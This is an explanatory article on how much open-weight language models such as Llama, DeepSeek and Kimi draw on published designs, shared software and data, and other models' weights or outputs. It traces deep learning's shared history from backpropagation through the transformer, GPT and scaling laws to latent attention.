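# How much open-weight AI models depend on earlier open research

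## What is an open-weight model, and what can it depend on?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download. The best-known examples are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, the DeepSeek models and Moonshot AI's Kimi. By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models trailed the best private ones by a few months. Their developers all build on earlier work, including published designs, shared programs and datasets, and sometimes the weights of an earlier model or the answers of a rival's product. People dispute how much each of these contributes. The dispute matters in practice because developers who depend mainly on published research should slow down when leading laboratories stop publishing. If they depend mainly on the answers of closed products, publication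 matters less than it otherwise would, and control over access to those products matters more.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Their final values are called the weights and are stored in a set of files. Anyone who has those files, enough hardware and a program to run the model can use it without going through its developer.

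Training begins with pretraining. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens, many of them from web text, and has it predict each token from the ones before. A procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue a text in almost any style but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

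Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe a typical sequence for a model that Swiss public institutions built. They trained it further on worked examples (supervised finetuning), then had it attempt problems whose answers a program can check and reinforced the successful attempts (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They then showed it pairs of answers and trained it towards the better one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers, although bigger pretraining runs still help. For example, Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement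 learning across hundreds of kinds of task, according to Kimi, the company's product site. The score on the company's own test of long coding jobs rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

Researchers estimate the arithmetic that training takes with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the result is in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To predict a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, so another four. Training the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model on 15 trillion tokens therefore took roughly 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Version 1.5 started from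 those weights and trained on 2 trillion more tokens, which by the same rule took 8.4 × 10²³ operations, about 13% as many.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. For these models, N counts only the parameters used for each token. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active. Training such a model takes about 620 billion operations per token, compared with 17 trillion for a model of the same size that uses all its parameters.

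The 6ND rule covers only a single training run. It leaves out the extra compute needed to relate distant parts of a long text, to generate text during reinforcement learning and, most importantly, to carry out the failed and exploratory runs that developers use to find out what to train. Published research can spare a developer much of that exploration, so 6ND is a poor way to estimate how much compute openness saves.

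### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, so that they can run or retrain it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, for example, have been available since 4 November 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and customers use it by sending text to a service and receiving text back. Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available closed model on 3 December 2026.

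A fully open model comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights. A current example is Apertus 1.5, from ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. Xu and colleagues released weights from several stages of training, the programs that prepared the data and ran the training, and a list of the datasets, all of which outsiders can download. Fully open models tend to be smaller than other open-weight models, and they are still weaker, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The suite in *Introducing Olmicro*, which the research institute Ai2 released on 30 November 2026, ranges from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The gap may be shrinking, since *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a 375-billion-parameter model as open source and ranks it first or second among open-weight models on most of its coding and agent benchmarks.

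Labels for open models are imprecise. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for models released with their data and code. The lecture places Nvidia's Nemotron models partway along a spectrum of openness because Nvidia published much but not all of their data. Amazon (2026) introduced its Ergo model as "fully open-weights", which covers only the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for software licences, and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. Licences also differ. DeepSeek's permits almost any use, while Lambert notes that Kimi K3's requires companies that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement above a threshold of $20 million.

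An outsider who has a model's weights can run, probe and alter the model, but how the developer produced those weights remains largely hidden. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says of this kind of release, "That's not an open model. That's open distribution." Without the training data, he argues, researchers cannot study how the data shaped a model's cultural assumptions and can only guess by observing the finished system.

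Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked what 41 releases disclosed about pretraining against 24 yes-or-no criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers' disclosures. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average, and the 14 fully open ones met 16.07. Part of that gap arises because access to code and data both puts a release in the fully open group and earns it points. The results for individual criteria are more informative than the averages. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 disclosed the size of the training corpus, but none disclosed its make-up by subject area, the training code, or data that outsiders could replicate. Some reports gave partial information that did not meet a criterion, such as processor hours without the required detail. Newer releases often disclose less than older ones. DeepSeek's first three releases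 met six criteria each, and the next three met five, four and three.

### What a new model can draw on

Some of what a developer takes from earlier work is knowledge, such as a design or training method that anyone can read about in a paper and try. Landay counts the transformer (the network design used in nearly all current language models) and mixture-of-experts routing among the advances that came from published research. Ideas like these come without working code or weights, so a developer who adopts one must still write the program, find settings that work and pay for the computing.

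Shared software and data save developers more work. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models, relied heavily on both. Its developers built their training code on torchtitan, a public library, and trained on Dolma 3 Mix, a public corpus whose licence lets anyone redistribute it with attribution. They then tuned the finished models on a published set of instructions. The Apertus team adapted Megatron-LM, an existing program for training very large models, instead of writing its own.

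A developer can also start from another model's weights, and so reuse the computation that went into training them. The amount reused varies widely. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes over all of Kimi K3. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model of 250 billion parameters that took about 2.3% of them from its predecessor, the part that still fitted after the architecture changed. Both developers reused their own work, but a developer can do the same with any weights it can download. Meta clearly expected this, since the Llama 4 licence requires models derived from it to include "Llama" in their names.

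The remaining source is another model's outputs. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Solar Open 2's developer trained twelve specialist models for separate fields and then distilled them into one. Here too the teachers were the developer's own, but a teacher can also be a closed model that the student's developer can use only through a paid service.

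The outputs of a closed model are not open research. A million answers from Claude show what Claude does, but not how Anthropic made it do that. If an open-weight model improves by learning from such answers, that is a spillover from a product (knowledge that one company paid for and another benefits from), not evidence that publishing research helps followers. The two are easy to confuse because a developer who uses only public material can still benefit from a closed product. A public dataset may contain answers from a closed model, and an open-weight model used to train others may itself have learned from one.

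Outsiders often cannot tell whether this has happened. One of Islam and Zaman's criteria required a developer to disclose how it acquired its training data, including whether it used models to generate some. Only five of the 27 open-weight entries met it. Their audit also did not cover post-training, which is when the Solar team distilled its specialists.

### Three claims inside "depends on"

Saying that a model depends on earlier work can mean that its developer used the work, that using it saved money or time, or that the model could not have existed without it. Each claim needs different evidence. A citation, borrowed code or a matching design can show use. Showing a saving requires comparing what the developer spent with what it would have spent otherwise, and the second figure is nearly always an estimate. Showing necessity is harder still, because it requires ruling out every other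 way to reach the same result.

A model can use earlier research without needing it, as Apertus 1.5 shows. Xu and colleagues let their model take in pictures and sound by turning both into discrete tokens, which the model then handles like text. They say they followed two earlier models, Chameleon and Emu3, but they also list other methods. LLaVA passes pictures through a separate encoder and feeds the result into the language model, and a recent Gemma model feeds in raw patches of the picture with no encoder. A team that had never heard of Chameleon or Emu3 could therefore have built a Swiss model that understands pictures.

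It is less clear whether borrowing the token design saved anything. Xu and colleagues report that their first full training stage with pictures and sound processed 5,474 tokens per second on each processor, against 5,300 to 5,500 for comparable runs on text alone. The design therefore added almost no processing time per token. This is a point in its favour, but the comparison doesn't measure how much time an encoder would have added, or how long the team would have needed to develop the token design on its own.

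Apertus did not need Chameleon and Emu3 in particular, but the alternatives are public too, so the example does not show that anyone could have built Apertus without any published research. A claim that a model needed earlier research has to specify which research, and by what date. For example, a laboratory that would have taken three years to find a method on its own did need the published version to release its model this autumn.

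### From LLaMA to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023 with its weights and the code to run it, as Young (2026) recounts in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*. Most of the later entries below come from Lambert's timeline. The last column gives Raschka's figures, where available, for how far a model lagged behind closed models on the day its weights came out.

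| Weights released | Model | Developer | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | – |
| December 2023 | Mixtral | Mistral | – |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| November 2025 | Olmo 3 (fully open) | Ai2 | – |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| September 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | – |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
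| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lead among open-weight models changes quickly. In September, Xiaomi took first place on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Franzen reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026). By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points on a related index from the same firm, which Raschka used because it keeps a common scale over time. Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323 points. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368.

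Raschka measures the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to the day an open-weight model with that score became downloadable. The length of the lag depends on the measure used. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, quotes October results from the Intelligence Index in which the Kimi model scored 55, ahead of every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Mozilla used data on the length of tasks that models can complete and estimated a typical lag of about 4.4 months. All of these comparisons use publicly available models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the real lag is longer.

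## How much did deep learning before 2023 rest on shared work?

Meta's researchers invented very little of the LLaMA model they released in February 2023. They used the transformer, which Google had published in 2017, with refinements from other laboratories' papers. They trained it on public data alone and wrote the training program with PyTorch, a free framework that Meta had started. They contributed computing power, careful engineering and a decision to train fairly small models on unusually large amounts of text.

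The shared research behind deep learning before 2023 had built up over about forty years. University groups did most of the early work and company laboratories did much of the later work, and each borrowed heavily from the other.

### Backpropagation and convolutional networks

Backpropagation calculates how a neural network's error would change if each weight rose slightly, which is the information needed to correct the weights. It starts from the error at the output and works back towards the input with the chain rule of calculus, reusing each layer's result for the layer below. This gives the answers for all the weights together and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. Nudging the weights one at a time and rerunning the network would take 60 million runs for a single correction to a network with 60 million weights.

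*Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) traces the first explicit, efficient version of backpropagation to Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis, which included FORTRAN code but did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos described a version in 1974 and Yann LeCun another in 1985. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method popular with their version, published in *Nature* in 1986. All of them shared the idea as a few pages of mathematics that any competent programmer could turn into code.

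Convolutional networks also began as a published idea. Kunihiko Fukushima described a predecessor in Japan in 1980, and by 1989 LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs were training such networks with backpropagation to read handwritten digits from the US mail. A convolutional layer slides the same small filters over every part of a picture, so it needs far fewer weights than a layer that connects every input to every output. In AlexNet, the network that made the approach famous in 2012, the first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 weights each, about 35,000 in total. Connecting every input to every output in that layer would have required about 44 billion.

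These ideas were in print for more than twenty years before most computer vision researchers used them. In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint, they recall that, around the time of their own success, a leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group because it used neural networks. They blame the delay on a shortage of labelled data and computing power.

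### ImageNet and AlexNet

The data came from ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues completed in 2009. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled what each picture showed. From 2010 the organisers ran a yearly contest with about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per picture, and its top-5 error was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. Every team trained on the same pictures and faced the same test, so the public results showed the whole field which methods worked.

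According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and in 2012 only one team did. That was the Toronto team of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton. The organisers' own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives these results for 2012:

| Team | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
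| University of Tokyo | 26.2% |
| University of Oxford | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA | 27.1% |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.6% |
| INRIA and Xerox | 34.5% |

An error of 16.4% is a fairer comparison for AlexNet than the 15.3% that many accounts give, because the lower figure includes networks that the team had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million pictures. The 16.4% comes from averaging five networks, but a single network's error was 18.2%, still eight points lower than the Tokyo team's.

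All six teams had the contest data, so access to it cannot explain the gap. The Toronto team had a fast program for running convolutional networks on graphics processors (GPUs) and two techniques from Hinton's group. One was a simple activation function that made training several times faster. The other, dropout, switches off half the units in a layer at random during training so that the network doesn't memorise its examples. The team also had Krizhevsky, who "made it work," Hinton told the Computer History Museum. The museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025) recounts that Sutskever talked Krizhevsky into the project in 2011 and that Krizhevsky spent the next year refining and retraining the network.

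The team published its method and publicly released its GPU library, cuda-convnet, but the original AlexNet source code was not released until March 2025. It belonged to DNNresearch, a company the three founded and Google bought, and the museum needed five years to secure its release. The versions in circulation until then were recreations from the paper, according to eWeek's *Revolutionary Code in AI History is Now Open Source*. Other researchers built deep convolutional networks without the original code. The organisers report that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used such networks, and that the number of teams rose to 24 that year and 36 the next. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rate as 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest.

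A paper, a library and a dataset were enough for AlexNet's approach to take over quickly, partly because the experiment was so cheap. Training the model took five or six days on two gaming graphics cards, which a university group could easily afford.

### Frameworks that anyone could use

Frameworks are more general than cuda-convnet, which handled a fairly narrow family of networks. The researcher writes down how the network turns inputs into outputs, and the framework computes the gradients by backpropagation and runs everything on a GPU. Before frameworks, anyone with a new design had to derive the gradients by hand, write code for them and find the mistakes.

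Torch began in 2002 at Idiap, a Swiss research institute. Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal developed Theano later that decade, and it became the first widely used tool that derived gradients automatically and compiled the result for GPUs. Yangqing Jia wrote Caffe as a student at Berkeley in 2013, and its users shared trained weights through a public "model zoo". Caffe spread quickly. Three teams in the 2014 ImageNet contest listed it among their key references, and by then Jia was on Google's winning team.

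Companies then took over developing the main deep learning tools. Google released TensorFlow in November 2015, and its white paper discusses Theano, Torch and Caffe as comparable systems. Facebook released PyTorch in early 2017, keeping Torch's numerical core but replacing Lua, a less common programming language, with Python. Both companies probably gained from giving the software away, since students arrived already knowing the tools and outsiders fixed bugs for free.

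Researchers switched frameworks several times in fifteen years, so no single framework was necessary. But having some shared framework saved a great deal of work, and still does. Torchtitan and Megatron-LM, the programs behind SwaFlow and the Swiss Apertus models, both run on PyTorch.

### Adam, residual networks and the transformer

Diederik Kingma in Amsterdam and Jimmy Ba in Toronto published Adam in December 2014. It decides how far to move each weight at each step of training. Leaving out a start-up correction and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the rule is:

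change in weight = −η × m / √v

Here η is a step size that the researcher chooses, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. A weight moves steadily when its gradients keep pointing the same way and moves less when they fluctuate. Kingma and Ba built on two earlier methods, AdaGrad and RMSProp. Hinton presented RMSProp in the slides of a free online course and never published it as a paper.

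Residual networks came from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing a year later. Kaiming He and colleagues had noticed that a plain network of 56 layers did worse than one of 20 layers, even on the examples it was trained on, so the extra layers were making the network harder to train. They had each block of layers compute a correction F(x) and add it to the block's input, giving x + F(x). If no correction is useful, the block can leave its input almost unchanged. With this change they trained a network of 152 layers and won the 2015 ImageNet contest. They published the design and put the trained weights online.

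Attention began in machine translation. The translation networks of 2014 encoded a whole sentence as one list of numbers before translating it, which made their translations of long sentences worse. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio instead had the network return to the source sentence for each word it produced. The network gives every source word j a weight aⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes the weighted sum Σ aⱼhⱼ, where hⱼ represents that word in context. They wrote the program in Theano.

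In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google kept attention and threw out the part of the network that read words one after another. In their transformer, every word attends to the others at once:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each word has a row in each of Q, K and V. Its Q row describes the information to look for in other words, its K row is compared with the Q rows of other words, and its V row holds the content to pass on. QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of words, d is the length of the rows of Q and K, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A GPU can process a whole training text in parallel because the calculation for each word doesn't need the result for the previous one.

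Almost everything around that formula came from elsewhere. Google's team put residual connections around every layer, trained with Adam and used public translation data. Training the larger model took three and a half days on eight GPUs, and the team released its code.

### What the first GPT took from others

OpenAI's later GPT models became the ones that rivals chased, but its researchers put together the first largely from other people's work. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, described it in June 2018. They pretrained a transformer to predict the next token in a large collection of books. They then trained it further on labelled examples of each task, such as answering exam questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main borrowings were these:

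| Ingredient | Use in the first GPT | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | The network | Google, 2017 |
| Decoder-only transformer | The variant that predicts the next token | Google, 2018 |
| BooksCorpus | Over 7,000 books for pretraining | Toronto and MIT, 2015 |
| Language-model pretraining, then finetuning | The overall recipe | Google, 2015; Howard and Ruder, 2018 |
| Next-token prediction during finetuning | An extra training signal | Cambridge, 2017 |
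| Adam | Adjusting the weights | Amsterdam and Toronto, 2014 |
| Byte-pair encoding | Splitting text into tokens | Edinburgh, 2015 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeping training stable | Toronto, 2016 |

The team also took its activation function from a 2016 paper, cleaned its text with two free programs, ftfy and spaCy, and used public tests. Sutskever, the last of the four authors, had been on the AlexNet team, and Kingma, who co-invented Adam, worked at OpenAI, so some of the borrowed knowledge came through staff as well as papers.

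Radford and colleagues combined existing methods and showed that the combination worked broadly. Earlier researchers who pretrained a language model and then finetuned it had used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, and had mainly tried to improve text classification. Radford and colleagues covered four kinds of task with one network by rewriting each task as plain text. For a multiple-choice question, for example, they joined the passage and the question to each candidate answer in turn, then compared the scores of the resulting sequences. The model set new records on nine of twelve datasets.

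OpenAI also tested the pretrained model on tasks before any finetuning. To judge whether a film review was favourable, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Performance on these tests rose steadily during pretraining. OpenAI's next models relied much more on this ability to do tasks without finetuning.

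The team also measured what some of its ingredients were worth by removing or replacing them:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full model | 74.7 |
| Without next-token prediction during finetuning | 75.0 |
| LSTM in place of the transformer | 69.1 |
| Without pretraining | 59.9 |

Pretraining raised the average score by 14.8 points and the transformer raised it by 5.6. These were the two largest measured gains, and both came from ideas that others had published. The extra training signal from Cambridge slightly lowered the average, although it helped on some of the larger datasets. The comparison probably overstates the transformer's advantage, because the LSTM had one layer and the transformer had twelve. A team without the transformer could apparently have built a respectable version of the first GPT in 2018. We can't tell from this experiment whether it could also have built GPT-3,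 which was more than a thousand times larger.

### BERT, the scaling laws and web text

OpenAI released the first GPT's code and weights, and within four months Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google borrowed from it in turn for BERT, which they published in October 2018. They trained BERT to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap, and part of the training data was BooksCorpus, which OpenAI had used for GPT. They made the smaller version the same size as GPT so that they could compare the two. Soon afterwards Google put the weights online under a licence that allowed commercial use. Pretraining the larger version took four days on 64 of Google's specialised chips, but someone who downloaded it could adapt it to a new task within a few hours on a single GPU. Hugging Face converted BERT to PyTorch that November, and the code grew into the library that many developers now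 use to load open-weight models.

Researchers also shared scaling laws, which other developers could use to decide how to spend their money. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as its size, training data and compute grow. They advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Several laboratories then trained very large models on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

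That advice was far off. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They thought Kaplan's team had erred by using the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the step size during training) for all its models, whatever the length of the run. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10²³ operations to train and Gopher took 5.0 × 10²³, and Chinchilla performed clearly better. DeepMind kept Chinchilla's weights and training data private, but other developers could easily use the published scaling rule, and Meta's team took it as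 the starting point for LLaMA.

Publication spread OpenAI's expensive mistake and, later, DeepMind's correction. If OpenAI had kept its rule private, fewer laboratories would have followed it, but DeepMind would have had nothing to check.

The text used to train large language models came mostly from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has copied large parts of the web since 2007 and lets anyone download the result. Filtered pages from it made up 60% of GPT-3's training mixture and, counting a cleaned-up version that Google released, 82% of LLaMA's. At the end of 2020 EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, published the Pile, which combined 22 sources into 825 gibibytes of text. Microsoft and Nvidia trained a 530-billion-parameter model partly on the Pile, and Meta trained LLaMA partly on the Pile's book collection, Books3, which consisted of pirated copies.

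### Common ownership and the quarrel over credit

Many deep learning researchers gave away work that had taken them years, a habit the sociologist Robert Merton had described among scientists long before. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), he argued that scientists treat findings as the common property of their community and publish them in exchange for recognition. Secrecy violates this norm, and disputes over who was first follow naturally from it, because credit is the only part of a discovery that a scientist owns. Merton also saw a conflict between this norm and patents, which give one party exclusive use of an invention, and noted that some scientists took out patents simply to keep their work available to the public.

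Companies don't have to follow this norm, but the ones that led deep learning hired academics who did. Google patented both dropout and the transformer, and its competitors have built on both for years.

The best-known quarrel over credit involves Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory in Switzerland produced the LSTM. Besides his case for Linnainmaa, his *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) traces work on gradients in multi-stage systems to the early 1960s. When LeCun, Bengio and Hinton reviewed the field in *Nature* in 2015, Schmidhuber published a complaint that they had cited one another and neglected the true pioneers. LeCun told the *New York Times* the following year that Schmidhuber was obsessed with recognition and claimed credit he did not deserve. In 2020, Hinton said that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, that he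 and his co-authors had not known of the earlier inventors when they first published, and that his contribution was to show that the method could learn interesting internal representations.

Schmidhuber also says that residual networks are a special case of highway networks, which his group published in May 2015, seven months before Microsoft's paper on residual networks. A highway network has learned gates that control how much of a layer's input passes through unchanged, and it becomes a residual network when the gates are held open. Kaiming He and his Microsoft colleagues cited highway networks in their paper, but wrote that their own shortcuts need no gates or extra parameters and that nobody had shown highway networks gaining accuracy at depths beyond 100 layers.

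Schmidhuber seems right about most of the dates, and Hinton is right that publishing a method first is a different achievement from making it work. The two sides hardly disagree about whether later researchers depended on published work. If anything, Schmidhuber's history makes publication look less powerful, because it shows good ideas going unused for decades after they were published.

### Would someone else have found it soon?

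Merton collected cases in which two people made the same discovery independently, and called them multiples. Such cases can make it seem that neither person was needed. In 1961 he proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, even those that seem to have a single discoverer. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay from the University of Turku, gives his example of Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished. Other scientists later found them independently.

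Separate groups in deep learning often arrived at similar ideas within a few years of each other. Highway and residual networks appeared less than a year apart. In 2009, a group at New York University tried a close relative of the simple activation function that Krizhevsky's team credited in 2012 with much of AlexNet's speed. Researchers at Baidu reported in December 2017 that error scaled regularly with data and model size, two years before Kaplan's team did. In 2011, Dan Cireşan and others in Schmidhuber's laboratory won a traffic-sign contest with convolutional networks on GPUs, an approach very similar to AlexNet's, and Krizhevsky's team cited their work. If Krizhevsky's team at Toronto had not entered the ImageNet contest in 2012, another group would probably have brought such a network to ImageNet within a year or two.

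Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, warned against overstating this. Historians know who solved a problem but seldom how many people tried and failed, so nobody can say how many scientists it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time. If fewer people work on a problem, a discovery that looked inevitable may not come for years. He also pointed out that a published result can go unnoticed until someone rediscovers it. This fits Linnainmaa's thesis fairly well, since fifteen years passed between it and the many neural-network versions of the mid-1980s.

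Multiples are also weak evidence that open research as a whole didn't matter, because the people who made these discoveries were reading the same papers and testing their ideas on the same public data, often with the same free software. That is a large part of why they arrived at similar answers at about the same time. The recent cases suggest that if one laboratory had kept one result secret, others would have found it within months or a few years. They are little evidence of what would have happened if everyone had kept everything secret, since the rediscoverers would then have lacked most of what they worked from.

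### What sharing did not supply

The most obvious gap was in computing power, and it widened quickly. AlexNet took about 11 GPU-days to train. Meta's largest LLaMA model took about 43,000 (2,048 GPUs for roughly three weeks), on much faster processors. In 2013 any group interested in vision could repeat the leading experiment after reading the paper. By 2022 at most a few dozen organisations could afford to repeat the equivalent language-model experiments, however much the papers disclosed. Leading developers had also begun to disclose less, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and GPT-3.

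Papers did not convey skill well either. Google could read the AlexNet paper and download cuda-convnet like everyone else, yet in 2013 it bought DNNresearch, which had three employees and no products. It paid $44 million, according to Cade Metz's history *Genius Makers*. Google evidently thought the three people had valuable knowledge that was not in the paper.

Some of the best data stayed private as well. By 2017 Google had an internal collection of 300 million labelled images called JFT-300M, compared with 1.2 million in the ImageNet contest, and its researchers found that accuracy kept rising as they used more of it. In 2020 a Google team showed that a transformer could beat convolutional networks at recognising images, provided it had enough pretraining data. The team published the design, the code, and weights pretrained on the public ImageNet collection. But they pretrained their best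 model on JFT-300M, which Google has never released, so outsiders could not train that model themselves, even with the published design and code.

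## How does a published design pass between laboratories?

Most developers of open-weight models publish technical reports that cite the papers behind their designs. Outsiders can use these reports to trace a component from its first publication through one laboratory to the next and see what each changed.

### From Llama to DeepSeek's first model

Meta made three main changes to the 2017 transformer for its first Llama model. For each change, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) cites the paper that introduced the idea and an earlier large model that inspired Meta to use it.

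One change was to normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range. Meta's team normalised the input of each part of a layer instead of its output, as OpenAI had in GPT-3. They did it with RMSNorm, which Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich had published in 2019:

RMSNorm(x) = g × x / √(mean of x²)

Here x is a list of numbers and g is a learned scale. The older method, layer normalisation, also subtracts the average of the list. Zhang and Sennrich found that networks train about as well without that step.

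The new activation function, SwiGLU, came from a 2020 paper by Noam Shazeer at Google and reached Meta through Google's PaLM model. Shazeer offered no explanation for why it worked and credited "divine benevolence". SwiGLU computes two lists of numbers from the same input and multiplies them entry by entry, so it needs three weight matrices where the older design needs two. Meta's team kept the total number of weights the same by narrowing the middle of the block by a third. If d is the width of the model, the older design has 2 × d × 4d weights and the new one has 3 × d × (8/3)d, both of which equal 8d².

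The third change was to how the network learns word order, which the attention formula ignores. In 2021 Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi, a company in Shenzhen, published rotary embeddings, which split each token's query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the score between two tokens only through the distance between them. For this change, Meta's team credited the GPT-Neo models from EleutherAI, the volunteer group that created the Pile.

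DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by a hedge fund, adopted all three changes in its first language model. Its technical report of January 2024 states that the detailed design largely follows LLaMA, and the model has the same 8/3 width. DeepSeek made the larger version deeper, with 95 layers against 80 in Meta's largest model. Rotary embeddings had passed from Shenzhen to a group of volunteers, then to Meta and back to China in under three years. *TinyLlama* (2024), published the same month, describes a much smaller model with the same three parts and cites Llama for two of them.

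Meta showed that these choices worked together in a model with 65 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek's engineers could have read the original papers without Meta's help. But Meta's result probably spared later developers many comparisons, though nobody has counted how many.

### How latent attention shrinks the cache

As a language model writes, each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Recomputing the keys and values of the whole text at every step would waste a great deal of work, so the program keeps them in memory. This store is the key-value cache. Each layer runs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and the cache grows with every token:

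bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

DeepSeek's first large model had 95 layers, each with 8 key-value heads. For every token, each head stored one key and one value, each made up of 128 numbers of 2 bytes, for a total of 389,120 bytes per token. A text of 100,000 tokens would fill 39 gigabytes for one user, about half the memory of a leading GPU at the time. The model already used grouped-query attention, a published method that saves memory by having several query heads share one key-value head.

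In May 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with its next model, DeepSeek-V2. Instead of storing keys and values, the program stores a short list of numbers from which it can recover both:

c = W_down × h

keys = W_K × c, values = W_V × c

Here h is the layer's representation of a token and c is the compressed list, with 512 numbers. The program stores c and another 64 numbers that carry the token's position, 576 in all. Grouped-query attention with 8 groups stores 2,048. The program doesn't even have to rebuild the keys, because the score between a query q and a key is

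q · (W_K c) = (W_Kᵀ q) · c

It can therefore transform the query once and compare it directly with the compressed lists.

DeepSeek reported that V2's cache was 93.3% smaller than its first model's. Latent attention accounts for only part of that reduction, saving 72% within a single layer at equal precision. V2 also had fewer layers (60) and stored each number in about 6 bits instead of 16. Its cache therefore took 60 layers × 576 numbers × 6/8 bytes = 25,920 bytes per token, or 6.7% of the first model's 389,120.

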